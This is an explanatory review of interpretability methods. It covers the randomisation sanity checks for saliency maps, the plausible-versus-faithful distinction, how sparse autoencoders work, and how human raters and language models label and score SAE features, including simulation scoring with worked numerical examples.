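# Interpretability ratings of sparse autoencoder features and the record of saliency maps

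## Saliency maps, sparse autoencoder features and what makes an explanation faithful

A neural network turns an input into an output through many layers of arithmetic. Interpretability research tries to explain the intermediate numbers, called activations, which a person can't understand by reading them directly. Since 2023, one of its main tools for language models has been the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that splits a model's activations into a long list of features. Researchers, or more often other language models, give each feature a short label such as "Arabic script" and then rate how interpretable it is, usually by reading the passages that activate it most strongly.

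Researchers disagree about how much an interpretability rating shows about a sparse autoencoder feature. Part of the worry comes from saliency maps, an older tool meant to highlight the parts of an image that matter to a classifier. People trusted these maps largely because they looked right, but in 2018 fairly simple tests showed that a few popular kinds hardly depended on the model. Some researchers suspect that relying on feature ratings repeats this mistake with text instead of images.

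### Saliency maps and why people trusted them

Write an image as a list of numbers x, and let S(x) be the score a classifier gives to one class, say "bird". A saliency method computes a second list of the same length, with one relevance value for each entry of x, and the user sees the result as a heatmap. The simplest method takes the gradient, ∂S/∂x, which measures how much the score would move if that pixel changed slightly. Gradient maps tend to be noisy, and researchers have proposed many variants:

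- Gradient × input multiplies each gradient value by the pixel's own value.
- Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank baseline image to the real one, then multiplies by the difference between the two.
- SmoothGrad averages the maps of several noisy copies of the image.
- Guided Backpropagation computes the gradient but throws away negative values each time the calculation passes back through a ReLU, the unit that keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero.
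- GradCAM works from the last convolutional layer and gives a coarse map. Guided GradCAM multiplies that map by the Guided Backpropagation map to get pixel-level detail.

A saliency map that highlights the bird in a photograph is persuasive because it marks the region a person would have chosen. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes the output of saliency methods as rich and visually appealing, but criticizes many studies of them for lacking a clear baseline for comparison. Without a baseline, nobody knows what the map would have looked like if the model had learned nothing.

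### The randomisation tests

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) supplied two such baselines in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. The first test used the fact that a method that explains the trained model should give a very different map once the training is gone. They took Inception v3, a standard classifier trained on the ImageNet photographs, and progressively replaced its weights with random numbers, from the output down through 17 blocks, until none of the training remained. They also randomised single layers one at a time, and repeated the test on smaller networks trained on images of digits and clothing. At each step they compared the new map with the original, using rank correlation between pixel relevances (with and without their signs) and two measures of visual similarity.

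The plain gradient and GradCAM changed substantially. Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM showed no change on any architecture or dataset, no matter how much of the network the researchers had degraded.

Integrated Gradients and gradient × input fell in between. In the paper's example, a photograph of a junco, the bird's outline stayed visible after several blocks of the network had been randomised, and the ranking of pixels by absolute relevance stayed similar. But randomisation scrambled the signs, which show whether each pixel counted for or against the class, and the signed rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. A person looking at the picture would probably have missed this change.

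The second test changed the data instead of the weights. The researchers shuffled the training labels and trained a new network until it matched them on more than 95% of the training images, which it could only do by memorisation. On new images it did no better than chance. They give the example that if an explanation stays the same after someone assigns diagnoses to CT scans at random, it cannot have explained anything about the link between a scan and its diagnosis. The gradient, SmoothGrad and GradCAM maps changed under this test. The Guided Backpropagation, Integrated Gradients and gradient × input maps changed somewhat, but they still gave positive relevance to most of the digit in the image, and a viewer could easily have mistaken them for a sensible explanation.

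A saliency map of an untrained network may look good because it picks out the edges in the image. Adebayo and colleagues found that the maps were strikingly similar to the output of an edge detector, an image-processing routine that uses no model or training data. For methods that multiply the gradient by the input, this is partly because black background pixels have the value zero and stay at zero whatever the gradient is, which leaves the shape of the digit visible. For convolutional networks, they analyzed a one-layer case and found that the gradient at a pixel depends only on which nearby units are active. That pattern is the same throughout a flat region but changes at an edge, so edges stand out even when the filter is random.

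Later work has narrowed these findings. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the result of the weight test depends on the task. Guided Backpropagation passed on images built to contain several objects, only one of which determined the label. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) argued that a method can fail for reasons other than insensitivity to the model's weights, and pointed out that Integrated Gradients passes if the maps are compared with their signs kept. The tests therefore do not establish which methods are worthless, but they do show that a good-looking map of an ordinary photograph is weak evidence about the model, since several methods produce one whether the weights are trained or randomized.

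In a follow-up study, *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) looked at how people use the maps. They asked 54 participants to act as quality testers for a company selling dog-breed classifiers, some of which were sound and others of which had a planted defect. Participants saw the images, the model's predictions and one of three kinds of map (gradient, SmoothGrad or Integrated Gradients), then rated from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend the model for sale.

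Participants gave the sound model median ratings of 4, 4 and 3 for the three kinds of map. They firmly rejected a model trained on partly wrong labels (1, 2 and 1) and a model with a re-initialised top layer, but they mostly cited the wrong predictions as their reason and seldom the maps. For the model that had learned to rely on the background, a majority noticed that the maps did not highlight the part of the image they expected. Even so, its median ratings were 2, 2 and 3, the responses varied widely, and some participants still recommended it.

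Adebayo and colleagues fairly note that anyone who knows dogs can check a breed prediction by eye, and that people might rely more on the maps in a task they know nothing about. On the other hand, the experimenters had planted the background defect and knew to look for it. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) found that such explanations work poorly when nobody suspects the spurious signal beforehand, which is when one would most want them.

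### Plausible and faithful

The usual vocabulary for what went wrong comes from Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, a paper about language-processing systems. An explanation is *plausible* to the extent that it convinces people, and *faithful* to the extent that it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. An explanation can have either property without the other. A Guided Backpropagation map that looks much the same after the network's weights are randomized is plausible but unfaithful as an account of what the network learned. Jacovi and Goldberg regard this combination as possibly the worst case. Their example is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and believes that the explanation is the model's real reasoning.

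They also argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by inspection, because anyone who needs the explanation does not already know how the model reached its decision and so has nothing to compare it with. When people rate the quality of an explanation, they therefore measure its plausibility. Explanations can also improve users' performance on a task without being faithful. Suppose a system highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the explanations that highlight content words and would make better decisions, even though the highlighting had nothing to do with the model's reasoning.

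Perfect faithfulness is too strict a standard for explanations. An explanation is shorter than the computation it describes, so it leaves something out, and a determined critic can always find an input where it fails. Jacovi and Goldberg call for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, which may differ across models, tasks or regions of the input. For SAE features, we should therefore ask how much evidence a good rating provides about the model.

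### How a sparse autoencoder works

SAEs exist because single neurons are hard to label. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), the Anthropic paper that did much to popularise the method, describes a neuron in a small language model that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. One proposed reason is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has neurons. It does this by giving each feature its own combination of neurons, or direction in the space of activations, which can work if only a few features are active at once.

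An SAE is an attempt to recover those directions. Let x now be a model's activations at one token (a word or piece of a word). The SAE first encodes x as a list z of feature activations, most of them zero:

z = ReLU(W(x − b) + c)

It then rebuilds x as a weighted sum of directions:

x̂ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

W is a matrix of learned weights, b and c are learned offsets, and each dᵢ is the direction belonging to feature i. A feature is thus a pair: a rule for when it activates, from the first equation, and the direction it adds, from the second. The full set of m features is the dictionary. Training adjusts all of these numbers to make the following loss small, averaged over many tokens:

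L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |zₘ|)

The first term penalizes poor reconstruction. The second, the L1 penalty, grows with total activation and so pushes most features to zero. λ sets the balance between the two. As Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) describe in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, newer designs often replace the L1 penalty with a direct limit on the number of active features, which also keeps most features at zero.

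For example, suppose the activations have two entries, x = (3, 4), and the dictionary has three features with directions d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (0.6, 0.8). Suppose also that b is zero, the rows of W equal the directions, and c = (−4, −4, −0.2). Multiplying x by W gives 3, 4 and 5. Adding c gives −1, 0 and 4.8, and the ReLU turns this into z = (0, 0, 4.8), so only the third feature fires. The rebuilt vector is 4.8 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.88, 3.84), which has a squared error of 0.04. With λ = 0.4, the loss is 0.04 + 0.4 × 4.8 = 1.96. Using the first two features instead, at strengths 3 and 4, would rebuild x exactly, but the penalty would raise the loss to 0.4 × 7 = 2.8. The penalty also makes a slight underestimate better than the third feature's exact strength of 5, which would give a loss of 2.0.

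Bricken and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion activation vectors from a one-layer model with 512 neurons, and studied one with 4,096 features most closely. At every size, the training loss has no term for what the features mean or for what the rest of the model does with the activations. The features are labeled after training.

### What a reader sees on a feature's page

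Most people encounter SAE features through a dashboard. Neuronpedia, a public site for searching more than 50 million features and similar objects, puts a short label, usually written by a language model, at the top left of the page. The top activating examples, the passages where the feature fired most strongly, appear below the label with the activation strength at each token. The page also gives the activation density (how often the feature fires) and the output tokens that the feature's direction makes more or less likely. Visitors can vote on labels, add their own and try the feature on new text. In one of Neuronpedia's labelling methods, the language model that writes the label receives the top activating tokens and about 24 tokens of context around each peak.

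Feature pages are messier than their labels suggest. One Neuronpedia page shows a feature from a dictionary of 32,768 features that fires on 0.056% of tokens (roughly one in 1,800). Its list of promoted tokens begins with "Grade" and "grade" but soon includes "corner" and "Gilbert". A reader will naturally label the feature as being about grades and ignore the other tokens.

How well a feature matches its label also depends on how strongly it activates. The feature that Bricken and colleagues labelled "Arabic script" is one of their cleanest. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature fires. That share is 25% when the feature is barely active and 98% when its activation exceeds 5, so a page that displays only the strongest examples overstates how closely the feature matches its label.

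### Three claims in "this feature means X"

When someone says that a feature means Arabic script, they may be making any of three claims.

1. The feature fires on X. It is mostly active where there is Arabic script and mostly silent elsewhere.
2. The firing reflects something the model learned. The pattern comes from training, and would not appear just because the text contains it or because the network has a certain architecture.
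3. The model uses the feature as X. Later computation takes the feature's activity and treats it as a sign of Arabic script, for instance by making Arabic characters more likely to come next.

A label can correctly describe when a feature fires even if the feature reflects nothing the model has learned. Bricken and colleagues point out that activations carry structure from the data as well as from the model, so an SAE might just be picking up correlations in the text. To check, they shuffled the entries of each weight matrix in their model and trained a new SAE on the shuffled model's activations. Many of its features fired on a single token, such as "span" or "file". The label "the word *span*" would be correct for such a feature, although the shuffled network had learned nothing about the word. The remaining features fired on odd subsets of recognisable contexts such as code, and the researchers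 could not find interpretations of them that made much sense. They took this as evidence that training adds structure of its own.

The third claim, that the model uses the feature, does not follow from the first two either. A model might compute something that tracks Arabic script as a by-product, with no later step that depends on it. Testing for use requires changing the feature and watching the output. Bricken and colleagues found that removing the Arabic feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic text, and that forcing it to its maximum changed what the model wrote. So there is good evidence for all three claims about this feature. But they say they chose their worked examples because these were easy to analyse, and rating thousands of features takes much less work than examining each one in this way.

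### The charge against ratings, and a first reply

The criticism is that an interpretability rating supports at most the first claim, but people read it as supporting all three. This applies to ratings based only on where a feature fires, which are the usual kind. *Towards Monosemanticity* is one exception, since its rubric also gave credit when a feature's effect on output tokens fitted the label.

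The slide from one claim to the next is easy to see in how researchers use the word "faithful". *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025), a paper on SAEs trained for specialised domains, calls an interpretation faithful when it picks out most of the text that activates a feature and little of the text that does not. *DECODE* (2026) describes interpretability metrics as a way to audit "explanation faithfulness". Both uses are reasonable if the label only has to be faithful to the feature's firing pattern. They fall well short of Jacovi and Goldberg's sense of the word, which concerns how the model arrives at its output, and a reader who knows the word from that debate will take a high score to mean more than it does. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a long treatment of deep learning theory, says that SAEs can produce "convincing-looking features" but agrees with the critics that researchers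 still have to show that those features mediate behaviour.

SAE features would not fail in quite the same way as saliency maps. A Guided Backpropagation map can stay the same when the network changes. An SAE feature is computed from the model's activations, so randomising the model and training a new SAE gives different features, but their interpretability ratings might stay the same. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) lists both feature attribution and sparse autoencoders among the methods that can give plausible-looking explanations of randomly initialised networks. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) report in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* that features from random and trained models often receive similar scores.

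Defenders of ratings can reply, with some justification, that a heatmap concerns one image and people mostly just looked at it, whereas a label is a general statement that predicts how a feature will respond to text nobody has examined yet. If a feature means Arabic script, it should fire on the next Arabic passage and stay silent on the next Russian one. Bricken and colleagues built their automated ratings on this principle. They had a language model predict a feature's activations on unseen tokens, with the label as its only information about the feature. Labels can fail such checks. The Arabic feature, for example, stays silent on the common prefix "al-", where a different feature fires instead. The argument that human judgement measures only plausibility is also somewhat weaker when raters compare labels with recorded activations, because the activations show how the feature actually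 behaves.

Heatmaps can be tested too. Jacovi and Goldberg observe that a heatmap is a claim about which parts of the input matter to the model, and that one can test it by deleting the parts marked as most relevant and seeing whether the decision changes. Few people who admired saliency maps did this. Such erasure gives evidence about the third claim, which concerns what the model relies on, whereas testing a label on new text checks only the first. The shuffled network had learned nothing, yet its single-token features would probably do very well on the label test, because a label such as "the word *span*" would correctly predict almost every new firing.

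## How people rate a feature from its strongest examples

The most direct way to check whether a feature fires on what its label describes is to have someone read the passages that activate it. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues trusted no metric more than human judgement of interpretability, and researchers who proposed new sparse autoencoder designs in 2024 ran their own human ratings. These studies are small and differ in which passages raters see and what they have to decide.

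### From recorded activations to a rating

The outline of the procedure is much the same in each study.

1. The researchers run the model over a large body of text and record how strongly the feature fires at every token.
2. They draw a sample of passages, either the ones with the highest activations or a spread from the whole range of activation strengths.
3. A rater sees the passages on a page much like Neuronpedia's.
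4. The rater looks for a pattern, writes a label if there seems to be one, and gives a verdict. This can be a single answer or a set of points from a written rubric.
5. The researchers turn the verdicts into numbers and compare groups, for instance features against neurons, or one SAE design against another.

In a blinded study, the rater does not know which group a feature belongs to, so a preference for one group cannot easily affect the comparison.

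### A rubric with fourteen points

Bricken and colleagues compared SAE features with the neurons of the same one-layer model. A single blinded rater did all the scoring: Adam Jermyn, one of the paper's authors, who had also helped to write the rubric. He first formed an interpretation from the activations and from the output tokens that the feature promotes, then gave points for:

- his confidence in the interpretation (0 to 3)
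- how well the strongly activating tokens fit it (0 to 5)
- how well the promoted output tokens fit it (0 to 3)
- whether any promoted tokens that did not fit were clearly separate, in size of effect, from those that did (0 or 1)
- how specific the interpretation was (0 to 3)

The maximum is 14 rather than 15 because the fourth item is about output tokens that don't fit, and a feature whose output tokens all fit has none.

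The researchers divided the activation range, from zero to the maximum, into 11 equal intervals, and Jermyn scored individual intervals against his overall interpretation of the feature or neuron. He scored 412 intervals across 162 features and neurons, an average of two to three each. The median feature interval scored 12, while the median neuron scored 0, which means he could not form a hypothesis about it.

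A rater's preferences can't easily explain a 12-point gap, even if Jermyn could sometimes guess whether he was looking at a feature or a neuron. The absolute scores are less reliable, partly because the researchers had already excluded 460 of the 4,096 features, about 11%, that never fired in 100 million examples or fired on fewer than one in a million. They say almost none of the very rare ones are interpretable. Under the rubric, the rater also judges an interpretation by the same activations and output tokens that suggested it, so a high score partly reflects his skill at finding a description that fits.

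Bricken and colleagues considered features with scores above 8 quite interpretable, though they called this threshold very subjective. Only the rubric's two items on output tokens concern whether the model uses the feature, so a feature with a perfect firing pattern and no sensible effect on the output would still pass with 3 + 5 + 0 + 0 + 3 = 11 points. The two items did help separate the trained model's features from those of the researchers' network with shuffled weights. One group of features from the shuffled network scored zero. Another scored higher, but stayed below the trained model's features because it earned no points for output tokens.

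One reader who otherwise welcomed the paper complained that its description of the procedure was fairly vague. This reader accepted that the features were much more interpretable than neurons, but could not tell how useful the interpretations were in absolute terms. The rubric in the paper's appendix resolves part of the complaint, but it does not define the difference between a 3 and a 4 on consistency. There was also only one rater, so there is no way to know whether a second would have agreed.

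### Yes, maybe or no

Two rater studies from 2024 replaced the rubric with one question. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) introduced a design that works out whether a feature fires separately from how strongly it fires. To see whether the new features were also easier to interpret, the researchers gave five raters 150 features from the language model Pythia-2.8B and seven raters 192 features from Gemma-7B. Each rater saw features from the old and new designs in random order, without knowing the design, the layer or the part of the model. (The blinding had one lapse: because of a debugging problem, raters knew when a feature came from Gemma's attention layers.)

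For each feature, the rater decided whether they could explain its behaviour, especially on its strongest examples, wrote the explanation down, and answered Yes, Maybe or No. The researchers scored these answers as 2, 1 and 0. They compared ratings only within the same rater, model, layer and site, so that a generous rater or an easy layer would not distort the result. The new design scored 0.13 points higher on average, with a 90% confidence interval from 0 to 0.26 and a p-value of 0.06. The researchers concluded only that the new features were at least comparable.

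*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) used nearly the same procedure to compare three SAE designs on Gemma 2 9B. These were gated SAEs; TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of the most active features; and JumpReLU SAEs, which set any activation below a learned threshold to zero. Five raters each judged one feature from each of 81 SAEs, for a total of 405 ratings. This time they saw examples from the full range of activation strengths and decided whether the feature was mostly monosemantic, meaning that it responds to one thing. All three designs received similar ratings.

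Neither study could have detected a small difference. *Jumping Ahead* had 135 ratings per design, so a gap of ten percentage points in the share of Yes answers could easily be due to chance. In the gated study, only one person rated each feature, so we can't tell from its data how often two people would disagree about a feature.

*Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* notes that its evaluations do not test whether the features are causally meaningful steps in the model's computation, which is the third claim people read into a label. *Jumping Ahead* says it is unclear how well interpretability ratings track how useful an SAE is in practice, for example for controlling a model.

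### A rubric applied by a language model

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet. They wrote a rubric for how well a feature's label describes a passage that activates the feature, had Claude 3 Opus apply it, and checked a number of its ratings by hand. Opus rated about 1,000 activations for each of four features, labelled the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, transit infrastructure and popular tourist attractions. The researchers chose these four because their interpretations were straightforward, and warn that they do not represent the full set of features.

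In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) gave human raters a similar scale with four options: the label is unrelated to the text, is vaguely related to it, is incomplete but present in the text, or describes the activation of the tokens. The raters rated 700 passages for 81 labels, mainly as a check on automated scores.

Opus rated all the strong activations as closely matching their labels, but its ratings fell as activations weakened. The bridge feature seems to fire weakly on other San Francisco landmarks. Weak activations of the transit feature include mechanical instructions about which through-holes to use for particular parts. Templeton and colleagues suggest that activation strength may represent the model's confidence that a concept is present, or that the feature may respond weakly to related ideas. They also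 suggest that the SAE may have separated the features imperfectly, or that the label may be slightly wrong.

They call this measure specificity, but it is closer to what statisticians call precision: when the feature fires, how often is the concept there? A feature could do perfectly on it and still miss most of the text that fits its label. Templeton and colleagues say that they had more difficulty measuring that second property, sensitivity, in a rigorous way at scale. (They also steered the model with features, which tests whether the model uses them.)

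### What the strongest examples leave out

Bricken and colleagues scored intervals across the whole range of activation strengths because they thought their earlier work had relied too heavily on the strongest examples. Many neurons that respond to several unrelated things seem to respond to just one when a reader sees only the strongest examples.

The top examples cover very little of a feature's activity. A feature that fires on 0.056% of tokens, like the "grade" feature on Neuronpedia, fires about 5,600 times in ten million tokens. The peak firings in twenty top examples make up about 0.4% of that total. Suppose a feature with this many firings has 600 in text about school grades, with strengths between 7 and 10, and 5,000 in unrelated text, with strengths no higher than 6. All twenty top examples will be about school grades. Because sorting by strength has selected such similar passages,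 a rater will probably call the feature clear and specific, although the label covers only 11% of its firings.

An SAE feature adds its direction in proportion to its activation, which is a fair reason to give strong examples more weight. Templeton and colleagues found it encouraging that specificity was high where the effect on the model's behaviour is largest. But weak activations shouldn't be ignored, because together they can add up to more than the strong ones. In the invented case above, the 5,000 weak firings would total 15,000 units of activation if they averaged 3, while the 600 strong ones would total 5,100 at an average of 8.5.

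The choice of text also matters. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, a study of an older language model, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) reported that the same unit seemed to mean different things depending on which dataset its top examples came from. Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025) cite the study in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, warning that relying on the strongest examples can restrict a label to concepts that happen to occur in the corpus.

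Drawing passages from the whole activation range does not solve this, because they all still come from the same corpus. A rater who sees only news articles may give a feature a label that is accurate for news but wrong for computer code, and those articles won't reveal the mistake. The BERT result shows that such mistakes can happen, but not how often they happen with SAE features.

### Labels from the top and labels from the whole range

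Paulo and colleagues directly measured how sampling affects the labels a language model writes. Llama 3.1 70B labeled each feature after reading 40 passages of 32 tokens. The researchers compared three ways of choosing the passages: taking those that activate the feature most strongly, sampling at random from all passages that activate it, or taking a fixed number from each part of the activation distribution.

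They then tested the labels of more than 500 features. They tested each label on 100 passages that activate the feature, ten from each tenth of the distribution, and 100 that do not. In the detection test, a scorer reads the label and predicts whether each passage activates the feature. In the fuzzing test, it predicts whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate the feature. Random labels score about 0.51 on both tests.

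Labels written from the strongest passages had a median score of 0.72 on detection and 0.73 on fuzzing, compared with 0.74 on detection and 0.76 or 0.77 on fuzzing for labels from the other two samples. The gap is small, but the labels make different errors. Paulo and colleagues treat each label as a classifier of text. Labels from the strongest passages have higher specificity, meaning they correctly reject more of the passages that do not activate the feature, but lower sensitivity, meaning they miss more of the passages that do, especially those that activate it weakly.

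A label based only on a feature's strongest examples can be too narrow. For one feature, Llama used the strongest passages to describe the concept of a buffer, something that separates or protects one thing from another. With passages from the full range of activation strengths, its description also included "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy. The narrow label scored 0.74 on detection and the wider one 0.93.

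For a second feature, sampling passages from the whole range produced a worse label than using only the strongest ones. The strongest passages led to a label about food, leftovers and eating, which scored 0.89. The wider sample led to a label about tokens near prepositions, articles and words for possession or quantity, which scored 0.54, little better than guessing. The common pattern was harder to see when weaker passages were included.

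The buffer label describes the strongest passages well, so a test that used only those passages would have hidden its weakness. Paulo and colleagues criticise evaluations that use only such passages both to write labels and to score them. They compared labels written by a language model, so their results do not directly show what human raters would do. But human-written labels for 100 features got similar median scores (0.74 on detection and 0.75 on fuzzing), which gives some reason to expect that people face the same trade-off.

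### Several labels for one feature

If a feature responds to several kinds of text, a single label has to be either too narrow or too broad, so Kopf and colleagues propose writing more than one. Their method, PRISM, takes 1,000 excerpts spread over the top 1% of a feature's activation distribution. A sentence-embedding model turns each excerpt into a vector, placing excerpts with similar content close together, and a standard algorithm groups the vectors into five clusters. Gemini 1.5 Pro then labels each cluster based on the 20 excerpts in it that activate the feature most strongly.

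OpenAI had listed one neuron in GPT-2 XL as possibly having a single meaning, but PRISM gave it several labels, including quantities and time periods, personal experiences or opinions, and indefinite articles before certain nouns.

To score a label, Kopf and colleagues had Gemini write ten new texts that include the concept. The score, called AUC, is the share of comparisons in which the feature's average activation is higher on one of these texts than on one of 1,000 unrelated texts. A useless label should get about 0.5. The results below are for 60 neurons in GPT-2 XL.

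| Labels | AUC |
|---|---|
| GPT-Explain (an earlier method that writes one label) | 0.64 |
| PRISM, one label | 0.75 |
| PRISM, average of five labels | 0.65 |
| PRISM, best of five labels | 0.85 |
| Labels taken from other neurons, average of five | 0.52 |
| Labels taken from other neurons, best of five | 0.65 |

PRISM's headline score is 0.85, against 0.64 for GPT-Explain, but PRISM is scored on the best of five labels, which raises its score. Even when the labels belonged to other neurons, the best of five scored 0.65, about the same as GPT-Explain's single label for the right neuron. PRISM scores 0.75 when restricted to one label, so about half of its improvement over GPT-Explain doesn't come from describing several concepts. Some of the other half probably comes from having five attempts.

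PRISM's best label did not improve AUC for SAE features. It scored 0.57 on GPT-2 Small, the same as a competing method, and 0.54 on Gemma, where the other method scored 0.58. Kopf and colleagues conclude that neurons give more reliable interpretations than SAE features, the opposite of what Jermyn's ratings showed. Their AUC formula may be partly responsible. As written, it counts a tie as a failure, and a feature that rarely fires may have an average activation of zero on both texts. Ties would also help explain why the average PRISM label on Gemma scored 0.43, which is below chance.

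PRISM also keeps much of the selection effect because it draws only on the top 1% of the distribution. Kopf and colleagues also tested excerpts from each quarter of the distribution in GPT-2 XL. The best labels from the top quarter scored 0.85. Those from the lower three quarters scored between 0.69 and 0.74, not far above the 0.65 for labels taken from other neurons.

Seven people also labeled the clusters by hand for a total of eight neurons and SAE features, and rated how similar the five labels for each were, from 0 to 1. Their ratings broadly agreed with PRISM's measure of similarity. One GPT-2 XL neuron got 0.40 from the participants and 0.38 from PRISM. Two Gemma SAE features got 0.90 and 0.80 from the participants, which suggests that each feature's labels mostly described one thing. The survey took 140 minutes on average, or 17.5 minutes for each neuron or feature. At that pace,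 one person would need almost 1,200 hours to label and rate the 4,096 features that Bricken and colleagues found in a one-layer model.

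## Explain-then-simulate scoring

Labelling millions of features by hand would take too long at 17.5 minutes each, so researchers have used language models for both the labelling and the rating. Most started from a method that OpenAI published in May 2023 in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write a label for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older model with 1.5 billion parameters. They rated each label by how well a language model could use it to predict the neuron's activations on other text. The method works on anything that produces a number at each token, and researchers soon applied it to SAE features.

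### From activations to predictions

1. The researchers run the model under study over a large set of excerpts, each 64 tokens long, and record the neuron's activation at every token.
2. GPT-4, as the explainer, reads the five excerpts with the highest activations and writes a short label.
3. GPT-4, now as the simulator (this method's name for the scorer), gets the label and some new excerpts without their activations. It predicts the activation at each token on a scale from 0 to 10.
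4. The researchers calculate the correlation between the predicted and the recorded activations, which is the simulation score.

Later descriptions differ on how many excerpts the first step uses. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) gives 60,000, while *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024), a set of class notes, gives 50,000.

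The explainer reads a simplified version of the activations. According to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), the researchers set negative values to zero and rescaled the rest to whole numbers from 0 to 10, so each line of the prompt is a token followed by its number. Because such a scale depends on the largest activation, one outlier can make ordinary activations hard to tell apart. If a feature once reaches 50 but otherwise fires at strengths between 2 and 4, all its ordinary firings become 0 or 1.

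The simulator is a language model, so it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Researchers calculate the predicted activation by averaging the numbers from 0 to 10, each weighted by the probability the simulator assigns to it. If the simulator gives 70% to 7, 20% to 8 and 10% to 0, the predicted activation is 0.7 × 7 + 0.2 × 8 + 0.1 × 0 = 6.5.

The simulator can produce these probabilities in two ways. In the token-by-token variant, it runs once for every token. In the all-at-once variant, the prompt contains a few worked examples and then the whole excerpt, with the word "unknown" in place of each activation. A single run then gives the probabilities at every position, so a 64-token excerpt takes one run instead of 64. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) reuses this prompt with a small open-weight model as the simulator.

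Both variants need the token probabilities, which OpenAI did not offer to outside users for GPT-4 in 2023. Lee and colleagues therefore used a version of GPT-3.5 as their simulator. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) avoids the problem by asking Gemini Flash, a Google model, to write out a list of numbers between 0 and 10.

### The correlation, and what calibration adds

Let a₁ … aₙ be the recorded activations and p₁ … pₙ the predictions, with averages ā and p̄. The score is the Pearson correlation:

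r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(pᵢ − p̄) / √( Σ(aᵢ − ā)² × Σ(pᵢ − p̄)² )

The score is 1 when the predictions rise and fall in exact proportion to the activations and 0 when there is no linear relation between them. A negative score means the predictions tend to be high where the activations are low.

Suppose a feature's activations on six tokens are 0, 0, 8, 0, 0, 2 and the simulator predicts 0, 1, 7, 0, 0, 0. The averages are 1.67 and 1.33. The numerator is 42.7 and the two sums under the square root are 51.3 and 39.3, so r is about 0.95.

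Adding a seventh token, on which the feature fires at 8 and the simulator predicts 0, lowers the correlation to 0.60. If the feature fired at only 2 on that token, the correlation would be 0.92. In the original six tokens, the simulator had already missed one of the feature's two firings, also of strength 2, and the correlation was still 0.95.

Doubling every prediction, or adding 3 to each, would leave the correlation score unchanged. This is convenient because the simulator's scale is arbitrary, and the neuron's activations might peak at 0.4 or at 40. But to put the predictions back into the network, we need to convert them to the neuron's units. Calibration does this with a straight line, k × p + c, where p is the prediction and k and c are chosen to minimize the squared errors. In the six-token example, k is 1.08 and c is 0.22, so a prediction of 7 becomes 7.8.

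After calibration, the predictions account for r² of the variance in the activations, which is 90% in the example. A label that scores 0.5 accounts for a quarter of the variance, and one that scores 0.15 accounts for about 2%.

### Top and random excerpts

Bills and colleagues scored labels in two ways. Random-only scoring uses five random excerpts, while top-and-random scoring uses five that strongly activate the neuron plus five random ones.

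Random text is the fairer test in principle because it shows how the neuron behaves in ordinary use, but five excerpts contain only 320 tokens. The "grade" feature on Neuronpedia fires on roughly one token in 1,800, so it has only about a 16% chance of firing in that sample. If it never fires, its activations are all zero and the correlation is undefined. Atkinson and Feucht give another reason for including top excerpts. A neuron that responds to several unrelated things may have no simple label, but top excerpts still let researchers check whether the method would work on units that respond to just one.

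Mixing top and random excerpts can make a poor label look good. Suppose four tokens from a top excerpt have activations of 6, 8, 6 and 8, and four tokens from a random excerpt have activations of zero. A simulator that can only tell the two excerpts apart might predict 7 for each of the first four tokens and 0 for the rest. Its predictions would have a correlation of 0.98 with the actual activations over all eight tokens, even though they don't distinguish between tokens within the top excerpt. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* also warns of structural shortcuts in the evaluation data, such as the order in which OpenAI's files list the passages.

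### What OpenAI found in 2023

OpenAI said that the vast majority of the labels scored poorly. A little over 1,000 neurons, about one in 300, had a label that scored 0.8 or more, and OpenAI described most of these neurons as not very interesting. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) cites an average score of 0.151. Scores were lower in later layers and fell sharply when Bills and colleagues applied the method to larger models.

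OpenAI reported that GPT-4's labels were worse than human-written ones, but apparently not by much. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, describe them as very close to the average human label based on similar data. *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024) notes that both kinds scored low. If people could not do much better, GPT-4's labeling skill was probably not the main problem. Many neurons may have no short description, or the simulator may have used good descriptions poorly. Atkinson and Feucht report that larger simulators did better but still did worse than people.

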